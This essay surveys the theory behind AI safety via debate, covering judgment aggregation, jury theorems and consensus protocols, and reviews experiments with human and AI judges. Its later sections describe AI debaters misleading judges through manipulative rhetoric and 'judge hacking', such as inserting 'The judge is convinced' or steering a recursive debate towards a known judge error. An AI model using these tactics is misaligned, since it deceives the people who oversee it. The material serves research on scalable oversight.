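The common prior is the easiest assumption to defend. Two copies of the same model probably come closer to having one than any two people do. Aaronson also asks why anyone should prefer their own prior, since for all they know it was "switched by accident" with someone else's at birth. But the judge in a debate doesn't have the debaters' prior, and may read the same evidence differently. A shared prior can also be wrong, and two copies with the same mistaken belief will agree on it very quickly. Nayebi's comparison of alignment methods lists debate as working without a common prior, though he notes that it relies on a correct and unbiased judge.

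The assumption of honest reports clearly fails. Crescenzi explicitly assumes that nobody lies or has strategic motives, and Aaronson lists defending opinions "out of sport rather than a desire for truth" among the reasons the theorem might not apply to real people. A listener learns from an opinion only if the speaker would have said something else in other circumstances. If the manufacturer of the faulty machine pays Alice to argue that the warranty doesn't apply, she will say 0 whatever her test shows, so her statement rules out none of the nine components. Bob can still say 1/2, but he and Alice will never agree.

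Rewarding debaters for accuracy would restore the incentive to be honest. If the penalty is the squared difference between a debater's estimate and the true value, the debater does best by reporting the estimate it actually holds. Frongillo and colleagues compare the exchange of opinions to a financial market, where each trader's offer reveals some of what that trader knows. But a trader who bets on next year's unemployment rate gets paid when the figure comes out. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up later, so the reward has to depend on the judge's verdict, and debaters gain by saying whatever persuades the judge.

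Bayesian updating is also a poor description of both debaters and judges. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. Aaronson shows that if both are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to average 90%. Few people enter an argument expecting that. To update correctly, Bob would also have to know what Alice would have said in every other possible situation. Aaronson gives a method for approximating this updating with limited computing power, but its running time is exponential in 1/(*δ*³*ε*⁶). To come within 25 points (*ε* = 0.25) with 75% probability (*δ* = 0.25), that expression is 262,144.

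Aumann's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect opposed debaters to converge. If debate works, it is because the debaters can show the judge evidence that the judge can check, which can succeed where an honest exchange of opinions fails. Suppose Alice has to argue that the two coins match and Bob that they don't, and both can see and reveal either coin. Whoever has the true answer will reveal both coins, and the judge doesn't have to trust either debater or share their prior.

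If each debater can reveal only their own coin, the judge also has to interpret silence, as with the seller's certificate. Suppose Alice shows heads. Bob will then hide his coin only if it is heads too, so his silence means that the coins match. A judge who misses this still puts the probability of a match at 1/2 and has to fall back on the default.

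## Can several judges reach one verdict without a default?

A judge who stays undecided needs a default, but a panel can sometimes do without one. If an odd number of judges must each answer yes or no to a single question, one answer always has a majority. Most verdicts, however, depend on several connected questions, and the majority answers can contradict each other.

### Three judges and a contract

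*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes this case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
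| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's answers are consistent. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The defendant wins if the court votes directly on liability, but loses if it votes separately on the contract and the breach and then applies the law. No vote is tied and no judge is undecided, so neither result comes from a default.

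List and Pettit imagine an even sharper conflict, in which three employees who own their company are considering giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would agree if the danger were serious, the device effective and the loss bearable, but each rejects a different one of these points. All three therefore oppose the purchase, although each reason for it has the support of two of the three.

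Neither way of voting is always more accurate. Suppose each judge in the contract case has an 80% chance of being right about each point, independently of the other judges and of the other point. The table shows the chance of a correct verdict on liability.

| What is true | Majority on each point, then the law | Majority on liability | Liable only if all three judges say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid contract and breach | 80% | 70% | 26% |
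| Only one of the two | 91% | 93% | 99.6% |
| Neither | 99% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

Voting on each point identifies more of the liable defendants, while voting on liability itself clears slightly more of those who aren't liable. Requiring unanimity clears almost everyone who isn't liable, but also clears about three in four liable defendants.

### Why no even-handed rule works

List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Their theorem covers any rule that turns the judges' answers into answers for the group, and it sets three conditions:

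- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of answers, provided that each judge's own answers are complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which judge gave which answers.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the judges' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

Suppose at least two people judge two separate points and the claim that both are true. No rule that meets these conditions can then guarantee that the group answers every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its answers.

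The contract case shows why. Two of the three judges support each of the statements "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three statements or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, it has to hold the defendant liable for breaking a contract that it considers invalid. For larger odd panels, the proof adds pairs of judges who cancel each other out, one accepting every point and the other rejecting every point. For even panels, the proof only needs the judges to be able to split equally on liability.

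The theorem would matter less if contradictions were rare. If judges answer the questions about the contract and the breach by flipping coins, majority voting produces a contradiction in about 9% of cases with three judges and 22% with 11, and the share approaches 25% as the panel grows. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) proves that any rule that avoids contradiction in almost all such random cases must nearly always match a rule of one of two simple kinds: one that gives the same answer whatever the judges think, or one that accepts a point only if every member of some fixed group accepts it. Real judges don't flip coins, so these results don't show how often a real panel would contradict itself.

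### Oligarchies with a default

Systematicity is the most demanding of the three conditions, because it forces the court to decide liability in the same way as it decides breach. *Consistent Judgement Aggregation* (Nehring and Puppe, 2007) drops both systematicity and anonymity. It still requires that the group's answer to each question depend only on the judges' answers to that question, that extra support for an answer never cause the group to reject it, and that the judges be able to bring about any consistent set of answers.

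This extra freedom helps very little. Nehring and Puppe prove that only oligarchies remain. An oligarchy with a default has a fixed group of judges, called the oligarchs, and a fixed default answer to each question. The court gives the default answer if even one oligarch does, and the opposite answer only if all the oligarchs agree on it. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2013) describes the same arrangement as a group that reverts to a default whenever the oligarchs disagree. A single oligarch is a dictator, so the default never matters. If all judges are to count equally, they must all be oligarchs, which makes the rule a unanimity rule.

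In the contract case, the default for every oligarchy with more than one member is no valid contract, no breach and no liability. Judge 2 therefore blocks the finding of a valid contract, and judge 1 blocks the finding of a breach. The court denies both findings, although two of its three judges accept each one. Its answers are consistent only because a single dissenter can override the majority.

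Reversing this default would bring the contradiction back. Suppose the court presumed a valid contract, a breach and liability, and dropped a presumption only if all three judges rejected it. If judges 1 and 3 found a contract but no breach, and judge 2 found a breach but no contract, all three would reject liability. They would not all reject the contract or all reject the breach, so the court would find both and still clear the defendant.

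If a machine is unsafe when either of two parts is faulty, a panel that decides each point separately has to presume that both parts are faulty. The logic of the question determines this default, so nobody can test the rule by reversing it.

For other questions, a panel that votes separately on each point and on the final answer can guarantee consistency only by letting one judge decide everything. One such question is whether two hidden coins match. Suppose the default is that both show tails and therefore match. One judge reports heads and tails, and the other reports tails and heads. Each coin then counts as tails because the judges disagree about it, but both judges agree that the coins don't match. Any other default fails in a similar way. The same problem arises with a rule that allows an AI agent's action if the user asked for it and it was either reversible or approved by a supervisor.

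### What a panel can give up

List and Pettit consider what a group gains by dropping each of their conditions. Majority voting gives consistent answers if the judges can be arranged in a row so that, for every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of judges, the majority's answers are then those of the judge in the middle. The three judges in the contract case can't be arranged this way. Judge 3 would have to be in the middle, but is the only one who finds the defendant liable, so the two who say no would be on opposite sides. Discussion may bring a panel's views into line, but no rule can guarantee it.

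Giving up anonymity means letting one person decide, at least when the majorities conflict. This removes the contradiction, but the verdict then depends on that person's accuracy.

Giving up systematicity is more attractive. The court can vote only on the contract and the breach, then derive liability from those votes under the law. With an odd number of judges, this always produces a complete and consistent verdict without a default. But someone must choose which questions to vote on, and that choice can decide the case. If the court voted on the contract and liability instead, the same majorities would find "valid contract" and "not liable", and the court would have to conclude that there was no breach.

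Debates that split a claim into subclaims work in much the same way, since people judge only the last subclaim. Such a debate can therefore reach a conclusion that most of the same people would reject if asked about it directly. The table of accuracies suggests that this isn't necessarily a fault, since voting on the separate points was better at recognising true claims.

A panel can also avoid the need for a default by leaving some questions open. Dietrich and List, in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, show that the only possible rules are still oligarchies if the panel treats every question alike, accepts whatever follows from its answers and adopts any set of answers that all the judges share. The panel accepts what all the oligarchs accept and leaves everything else open. If all judges count equally, the rule is again unanimity, and the court in the contract case would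 answer none of its three questions.

A panel can settle for less than unanimity if it also stops insisting on accepting everything that follows from its answers. List and Pettit cite a result that a panel voting on *k* questions never contradicts itself if it accepts an answer only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the judges support it. For the three questions about the contract, that means more than two thirds, or eight judges out of 11. If eight judges support each of three answers, at most three reject each one, so at most nine reject any of them. At least two judges therefore accept all three answers, so the answers must be consistent. The panel could add whatever follows from its answers, but it would then no longer be treating every question alike.

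Loosening the law can also let judges reach a consistent verdict without a default. Nehring and Puppe (2009), in *Justifiable Group Choice*, consider a defendant who can be liable only if they did a certain act, and who must be liable if they did it and no special circumstances applied. If they did it under special circumstances, the judges may decide either way. The court can then take a majority vote on the act and on liability, but accept that there were no special circumstances only if all the judges agree. This never leads to a contradiction. The court presumes special circumstances by default, but it needs no default for the verdict. Nehring and Puppe observe that an editor could use the same method to justify publishing a paper, with three referees voting on whether its results are correct, whether its ideas are original and whether to publish it.

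### Eleven judges and one question

A panel with only one question to answer can't contradict itself, but its voting rule still determines how often it needs a default. Suppose each of 11 judges is right 80% of the time and errs independently. A majority is then right about 98.8% of the time. All 11 agree on the right answer only about 8.6% of the time, and practically never on the wrong one. If a verdict must be unanimous, the default decides the other 91% or so of cases.

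Of the earlier 100 claims, 30 are true and 70 are false. A panel that rejects a claim unless all 11 judges accept it will judge about 73 correctly, and one that accepts a claim unless all 11 reject it will judge about 36 correctly. A majority vote would get about 99 right without needing a default. A compromise is to require eight votes for either answer. The panel then reaches the right answer about 84% of the time and the wrong one about once in 4,000 cases, and leaves 16% open.

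The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, assumes that voters are equally accurate, are each more likely to be right than wrong, and make their errors independently. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. But if each of 11 judges were right only 40% of the time, the majority's chance of being right would be about 25%, and adding judges would lower it further.

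The independence assumption is harder to defend. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and blame it for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. Judges who read the same debate also read the same misleading arguments. If one debate in ten is misleading, and each judge is right 87.5% of the time in ordinary debates but only 12.5% of the time in misleading ones, each judge is still right 80% of the time overall.

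| Judges on the panel | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one debate in ten misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 89.9% |
| Very many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 90% |

This fits the theorem that Dietrich and Spiekermann offer in place of Condorcet's, in which large groups are fallible but better than small ones. They argue elsewhere, in *Jury Theorems*, that independence and competence are in tension. Within the misleading debates alone, the judges in the example do err independently, but they are no longer more likely to be right than wrong.

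Adding judges can even make the verdict less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* mentions results in which a limited and possibly small group is best. If one debate in ten were misleading, and judges were right 85% of the time in ordinary debates and 35% in misleading ones, their average would still be 80%. A panel of 11 would then be right 91% of the time, and a panel of thousands only 90%.

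Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable. If the 11 judges err independently, they are unanimous 8.6% of the time, and only about one in four million of those verdicts is wrong. In the table's example of misleading debates, they are unanimous 23% of the time, but one in ten of those verdicts is wrong.

### When a single vote can block the verdict

So far the judges have voted for whichever answer their own evidence favours. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that a unanimity rule gives them a reason not to vote this way. The paper is about juries, but its argument applies equally to a panel that accepts a claim only if all 11 judges vote for it.

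A judge's vote then changes the result only if the other ten all vote to accept. If those ten vote according to their own evidence, they have all seen evidence for the claim. If the claim started at even odds, ten such pieces of evidence and one against make it 262,144 times as likely to be true as false. So even a judge whose own evidence counts against the claim should vote to accept it, because the vote matters only when that evidence is almost certainly misleading.

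If every judge reasoned like this, the votes would contain no information, so judges would have no reason to rely on each other. In the stable outcome, judges with evidence for the claim always accept it, while those with evidence against it accept it just often enough that accepting and rejecting are equally good for them. Judges with evidence against the claim accept it about 79% of the time if all judges are right 80% of the time, start from even odds and consider both kinds of error equally bad.

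| Rule for 11 judges | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Unanimity, each judge following their own evidence | Almost none | 91% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 14% | 37% |

When judges vote strategically, unanimity does worse than a majority on both true and false claims. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also find that a larger jury may convict more innocent defendants under unanimity. In this example, a panel of three would accept 8% of false claims, rising towards 16% as the panel grows. People may vote less strategically than the model predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, many participants voted against their own evidence under unanimity, but they still convicted fewer innocent defendants than under majority rule.

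Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replies that this model leaves out two features of real juries. One is the mistrial. Under the US federal rule that Povilonis (2026) quotes, a court may declare a mistrial if the jury can't agree, and the government may then retry the defendant. Disagreement therefore doesn't lead to acquittal.

When mistrials are possible, a juror's vote can matter in a second way. If the other ten jurors all vote to acquit, one vote to convict turns an acquittal into a mistrial. A juror with evidence of innocence is about four times as likely to be in this position as to be the only one holding up a conviction, so voting honestly is that juror's best choice. Coughlan shows that honest voting is stable under fairly general conditions once mistrials are possible, and that unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

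Repeating trials until the jurors are unanimous causes delay. With 11 independent jurors who are each right 80% of the time, a verdict would take almost 12 trials on average. Retrials also don't correct for misleading evidence. If new panels reread the debates in the earlier example until one panel was unanimous, about one verdict in ten would still be wrong.

The other missing feature is discussion. Coughlan shows that if all jurors would agree on the verdict after seeing all the evidence, they can tell each other what they know and then vote, and any voting rule will work. If they have different standards of proof and everyone knows it, every voting rule gives some of them a reason to lie.

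Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, study jurors who don't know each other's standards for convicting. In their example, each of three jurors has one piece of evidence. Cautious jurors want to convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, and severe jurors want to convict if at least one does. Before voting, the jurors report their evidence to each other, but nobody can check the reports.

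A severe juror whose own evidence points to innocence can have a reason to lie if conviction requires unanimity. This juror's report can change the verdict only when the other two jurors have both reported guilt and at least one of them is cautious. The severe juror wants a conviction in that situation, so falsely reporting guilt helps. If the other reports point to innocence, the juror can still vote to acquit, so the lie does no damage. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that the veto in favour of the default makes lying safe for the juror.

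Under majority rule, the lie can backfire. If the other two jurors are severe and both have evidence of innocence, a false report of guilt persuades them to convict, and the liar can no longer stop them. When the evidence is right 80% of the time, honesty is best for everyone as long as each juror thinks any other juror is 36% to 64% likely to be cautious. Under unanimity, no such range exists. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that jurors will share everything they know only if it is common knowledge that they would all agree on the verdict after seeing all the evidence.

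This result holds only when nobody can check what jurors report. Mathis (2011) finds that when jurors can prove what they know, the ranking reverses, and unanimity is the only rule that always leads them to share everything. A likely reason is that under unanimity a juror gains only by making the case against the default look stronger, so the others know how to interpret missing evidence, as with the seller's certificate. It would therefore help for each judge on a debate panel to point to the passage that persuaded them. Such remedies may not work in large groups. Odora's *Deliberation and Voting* finds that when voters' interests partly conflict and nobody can check what they say, truthful communication breaks down under every voting rule once there are enough voters.

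### Computers that have to agree

Computers in a network face a related problem when they must all agree on one value, such as whether a payment goes through. *Rational Consensus* (Halpern and Vilaça, 2020) gives the usual requirements: every working computer must eventually decide, none may decide twice, no two may decide differently, and the chosen value must be one that some computer started with, though it need not be correct.

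Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic program can guarantee such a consensus if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash. The other computers can't distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, and if they continue without it, it may have decided on a different value. The proof shows that the computers can start in a state from which either value could still be chosen, and that an unlucky order of messages can keep both values possible forever.

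The theorem doesn't imply that networks usually fail to decide. A program that flips coins can decide with probability 1. Deadlines also help. Halpern and Vilaça note that consensus is possible if every message arrives within a known time, even when some computers behave arbitrarily. But a deadline requires a rule for handling messages that don't arrive.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease included a default in their 1982 solution to the Byzantine generals problem. A commander and three lieutenants surround a city, and one of the four may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the commander's order. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the order was, then follows the majority of the order he received and the two they reported. A lieutenant who receives no order retreats by default.

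Suppose the commander is a traitor who tells lieutenant 1 to attack, tells lieutenant 2 to retreat and sends lieutenant 3 nothing. Lieutenant 3 records the default, "retreat", so all three count one report of "attack" and two of "retreat", and they retreat together. If the default were "attack", the same messages would lead all three to attack. Either default makes them agree, but neither is based on whether attacking is wise.

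If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, reversing the default changes nothing. Each loyal lieutenant counts at least two reports of "attack", whatever a traitor among the lieutenants says. The result passes the reversal test, but whether it is right depends on the commander's judgment.

Halpern and Vilaça study computers whose owners care which value wins. They also require fairness, meaning each starting value must win with a probability at least equal to the share of computers that hold it. If eight of 11 working computers start with the right answer, a fair protocol returns it only 73% of the time, whereas a majority vote always would. Owners can also cheat by pretending a message never arrived. To deter this, Halpern and Vilaça have the program give up on consensus whenever it detects an inconsistency. The threat works because they assume every owner prefers any agreement, even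 on a wrong answer, to none. It therefore gives owners no reason to favor the right answer.

### A debate with one judge

Few of these results apply directly to a debate with one judge. List and Pettit's theorem needs at least two people, and a single judge with complete and consistent views can answer all three questions about the contract without a default. Such a judge also has no colleagues' votes to second-guess. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem doesn't show that debates can't end, because debaters take turns up to a fixed limit and don't have to agree.

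Asking one judge several times doesn't create a panel in Condorcet's sense. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the AI judge's eight votes can all repeat the same misreading of an argument.

A single judge can also face a version of the doctrinal paradox. Suppose a judge gives "valid contract" and "breach" a 70% chance each and considers the two independent. The chance that both are true, which liability requires, is then 49%. If the judge must answer yes to anything more likely than not and no to anything less likely, they will find that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it, but that the defendant isn't liable. The probabilities are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the judge turns them into yes-or-no answers. The rules of the debate then have to specify which answer counts, as they would for a panel.

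## Do human judges end up closer to the truth after a debate?

In the first experiments with human judges, reported by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues took questions from the same collection but allowed longer debates and let the judge question the debaters. Their judges answered correctly more often with two debaters than with a single adviser.

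### Judges who can't read the story

Each question was about a science-fiction story, averaging 28,000 characters, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. A debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge knew they were exact. Most readers given 45 seconds with the story had got these questions wrong, while all those given unlimited time had got them right. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, acted as debaters and judges. In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 argued in place of the human debaters.

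| Who argued | Judge right after debate | Judge right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The ten-point difference with human debaters is larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 there was no clear difference, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. An opponent may therefore help most when the adviser is good at misleading people, and oversight has to prepare for such advisers. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy about four months after the debates began, and the participants changed over that time.

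The judges' scores look less impressive than their accuracy. Under the scoring formula described earlier, a judge who stops at once with even odds gets −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so they would have scored better in the consultancies by stopping at once with even odds. They lost points for extra rounds and for confident mistakes. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

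Some of the judges' mistakes look avoidable. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not made good use of the evidence in the story. In a third of all the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters could not answer the judge's latest reasoning.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of hidden text with stronger AI debaters, which drafted each argument 16 times and submitted the best version. The debates helped human judges substantially, and human judges did better than AI judges under every protocol. Verdicts were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one in this setting.

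Hidden text makes the judge's situation unusual in two ways. First, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes, the experimenters artificially restrict the judge to short verified quotations. Second, those quotations give the judge information that no amount of thinking could have revealed. Like the single pixel in the debate about a cat or a dog, a verified quotation can't be false. A judge who has the same information as the debaters, but understands it less well, gets no such help. For AI judges in that position, debate was not significantly better than asking them the question directly.

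Unusually, the judges also started with almost no opinion about which answer was right. Before reading any arguments, Michael and colleagues' judges put the probability of either answer between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. This makes it easy to credit the debate with any improvement. But because hardly anyone started out firmly right or firmly wrong, the experiment can't show whether debate moves those two kinds of judge equally.

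### Judges who already have an opinion

People who have an opinion may read new evidence as support for it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. People who checked an AI system's answers by researching them online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. The judges assessed factual claims through either debate, in which two AI advisers presented opposing evidence, or consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one side. Debate led to 10% higher accuracy than consultancy overall. Accuracy improved by 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptical judges, even though the sceptical judges had more mistakes to correct.

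Many people have fixed views on COVID-19. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, exascale computing and supersonic aircraft. Their 507 participants first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or have not built aircraft that fly reliably above the speed of sound. About half chose the true one. They then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and gave up. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, most of them answered the specific question again.

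Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, argued for the two specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words. They had no secret text, and the judge had no verified quotations. The counts below come from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report for judges who worked alone.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right at the start | 38 | 41 |
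| Gave up the right answer | 4 (11% of those) | 18 (44% of those) |
| Wrong at the start | 54 | 39 |
| Changed to the right answer | 19 (35% of those) | 16 (41% of those) |
| Accuracy before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Consultancy changed many people's answers, but the changes were almost evenly split between wrong to right and right to wrong. It also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100. Debate changed fewer answers and raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, but nearly five people switched from a wrong answer to the right one for each person who did the reverse. The improvement in accuracy after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028, adjusted for the number of tests).

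About a third of the judges who started with the wrong specific answer corrected it, whether their general belief was true (6 of 18) or false (13 of 36). But judges with a false general belief started out much less accurate, with 20% right, and reached only 44% after the debate, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The headline gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. Two other groups, totaling 232 people, read debates in the same way before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Of the 167 people who started out wrong, 58 (35%) changed to the right answer, while 25 of the 157 who started out right (16%) gave up that answer.

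If these rates applied to every group of judges, debate would raise accuracy only for groups that start out less than about 69% right. A group that started out 90% right would lose about 14 points as people abandoned correct answers and gain only 3 or 4 as others corrected wrong ones. People who know a subject well are probably harder to talk out of the truth, so the true limit may be higher. But in an experiment whose judges start near 50%, debate has a lot of room to help and relatively little to do harm.

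Carro and colleagues told each debater to argue consistently with the general statement on its side, so that the two would not drift towards the same position. This rule may have made lying harder. A debater who denied the 1970s ban had to maintain that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, while its opponent pointed to Concorde. Without the rule, a liar would probably have conceded Concorde and lied only about American policy. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

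Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. This is possible, but their experiment was too small to establish it. In it, 89 people answered one question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same subject. For example, someone who had read about the ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The number who answered correctly rose from 45 (50.6%) to 52 (58.4%). This result is not significantly better than guessing (adjusted p = 1.0), and the second question may simply have been easier. The claim relies mainly on accuracy being about the same as after an ordinary debate, but the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better. Judges with a false general belief gained 17 points, while those with a true one lost 2.

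### Voting and talking it over

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. Some participants discussed the debate online for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, and then gave individual verdicts. Others discussed it with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. For the voting results, the researchers afterwards grouped people who had read the same debate into threes, so the voters never met and did not know they were voting.

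| Procedure | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion among people (127 people) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models (105 people) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote (72 groups of three) | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence (the same 72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Discussion among people did not improve their accuracy beyond what they had gained from the debate. Of the 127 people, seven switched away from the right answer and six switched to it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Consultancy also mostly made people more confident.

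The gains for voting are the largest in the study and statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.028), but they are measured from votes before the debate to votes after it, so most of the improvement must come from the debate. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would produce a correct majority 65% of the time, which is about what these groups achieved. Weighting votes by confidence got 47 of the 72 groups right instead of 45, too small a difference to show that it is better.

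Carro and colleagues found that who was in a group affected its accuracy much more than how it counted votes. After the debate, the majority was right in 83% of groups where most members had started with the true general belief, but in only 42% of the other groups.

Only AI panels had to reach a consensus, and this requirement made them less accurate. When three copies of one model had to agree, the share of correct verdicts fell from 49% to 44%, mainly because panels with a correct majority abandoned the correct verdict during discussion. In panels of seven copies that did not have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 17% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 9% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas, where the rates were 11% and 28%. People may behave differently, but we can't assume that the right side will win the argument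 when judges must agree.

The participants' confidence was at least somewhat informative. Of the verdicts given with a confidence of 75 or more after the debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all verdicts. Of those given with a confidence of 85 or more, 75% were right, but these made up only 28% of all verdicts. Everyone had to choose one of the two statements, so the 61% figure includes people who were more or less guessing.

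### Rhetoric that works for either side

Another experiment from October 2026 gave much less encouraging results. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about four detective stories they had not read. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the whole story and instructions not to invent facts. In one story, a school's star quarterback has disappeared, and the judges must decide whether he staged it or his mother is behind it. She says that he left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter that morning, but the lunch is in his locker at school.

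In most of the debates, one side also used a manipulative style. It kept returning to facts from its own opening (anchoring), padded its case with extra detail, used professional-sounding jargon, or relied on a logical fallacy. The side accusing the actual culprit used each style as often as the other side did, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

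On average, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, but none was significant by itself. The 8.6 points are half the difference between the last two rows of this table:

| Who used a manipulative style | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
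|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 71% |
| First speaker | 148 | 67% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 50% |

The second speaker did better with manipulation than without it, and the first speaker did slightly worse. With just 72 people in the first row, this could easily be chance, but "whichever side used it" describes the average across the two speakers better than it describes each of them.

The researchers also selected the debates for their effect. They showed each manipulated debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the manipulating side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated it again. The result therefore doesn't show how much jargon or padding usually matters. This selection is less of a flaw for oversight, because training also favours whatever wins. A debater trained on people's verdicts would be selected for its effect on people,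 and could be more persuasive than these debates were. But the study doesn't show whether training would produce such styles, because Liu and colleagues told the debaters to use them.

A more basic problem is that people identified the culprit in only 51% of debates where neither side used manipulation, hardly better than chance. This may be partly because the researchers always paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of the story had found most suspicious. The judges also had no verified quotations and could not ask questions or request another round. Michael and colleagues' judges had all three, as well as skilled human debaters, and were right 84% of the time.

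Liu and colleagues find that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order. But each story had a fixed order, so they were comparing two stories with two others, and the two in which that side spoke second may just have been harder.

People were poor at noticing manipulation, reporting bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the others. The 30% who correctly identified the manipulating side agreed with it less often than the rest did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. They may have distrusted that side because of its style, even when it was right. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, so the confidence filter that helped in Carro and colleagues' study would not have helped here.

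What a judge paid attention to may matter more. Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence, such as the lunch in the locker, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Looking for physical evidence may help, or careful readers may just be more likely to mention it. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that have judges assess the evidence and the replies before they decide.

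Liu and colleagues did not ask judges for an opinion before the debate, so their results can't show whether people who would have guessed right were easier or harder to mislead than those who would have guessed wrong.

### Mistakes that a debater can aim for

Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In a crude example from an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, an AI system that trained without an opponent learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) discuss a subtler kind in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper's argument is that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win debates that split a claim into smaller and smaller parts.

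The debate about counting primes shows how this could happen. There are 31 primes from 0 to 127. Suppose the judge makes the easy mistake of thinking that 91 (7 × 13) is prime. Alice claims that there are 32 primes, and at every split she adds the extra one to the half that contains 91. Bob correctly disputes that half each time. After seven splits only 91 is left, and the judge calls it prime and rules for Alice. The judge is right about 127 of the 128 numbers (more than 99%), but Alice can win with the same lie every time.

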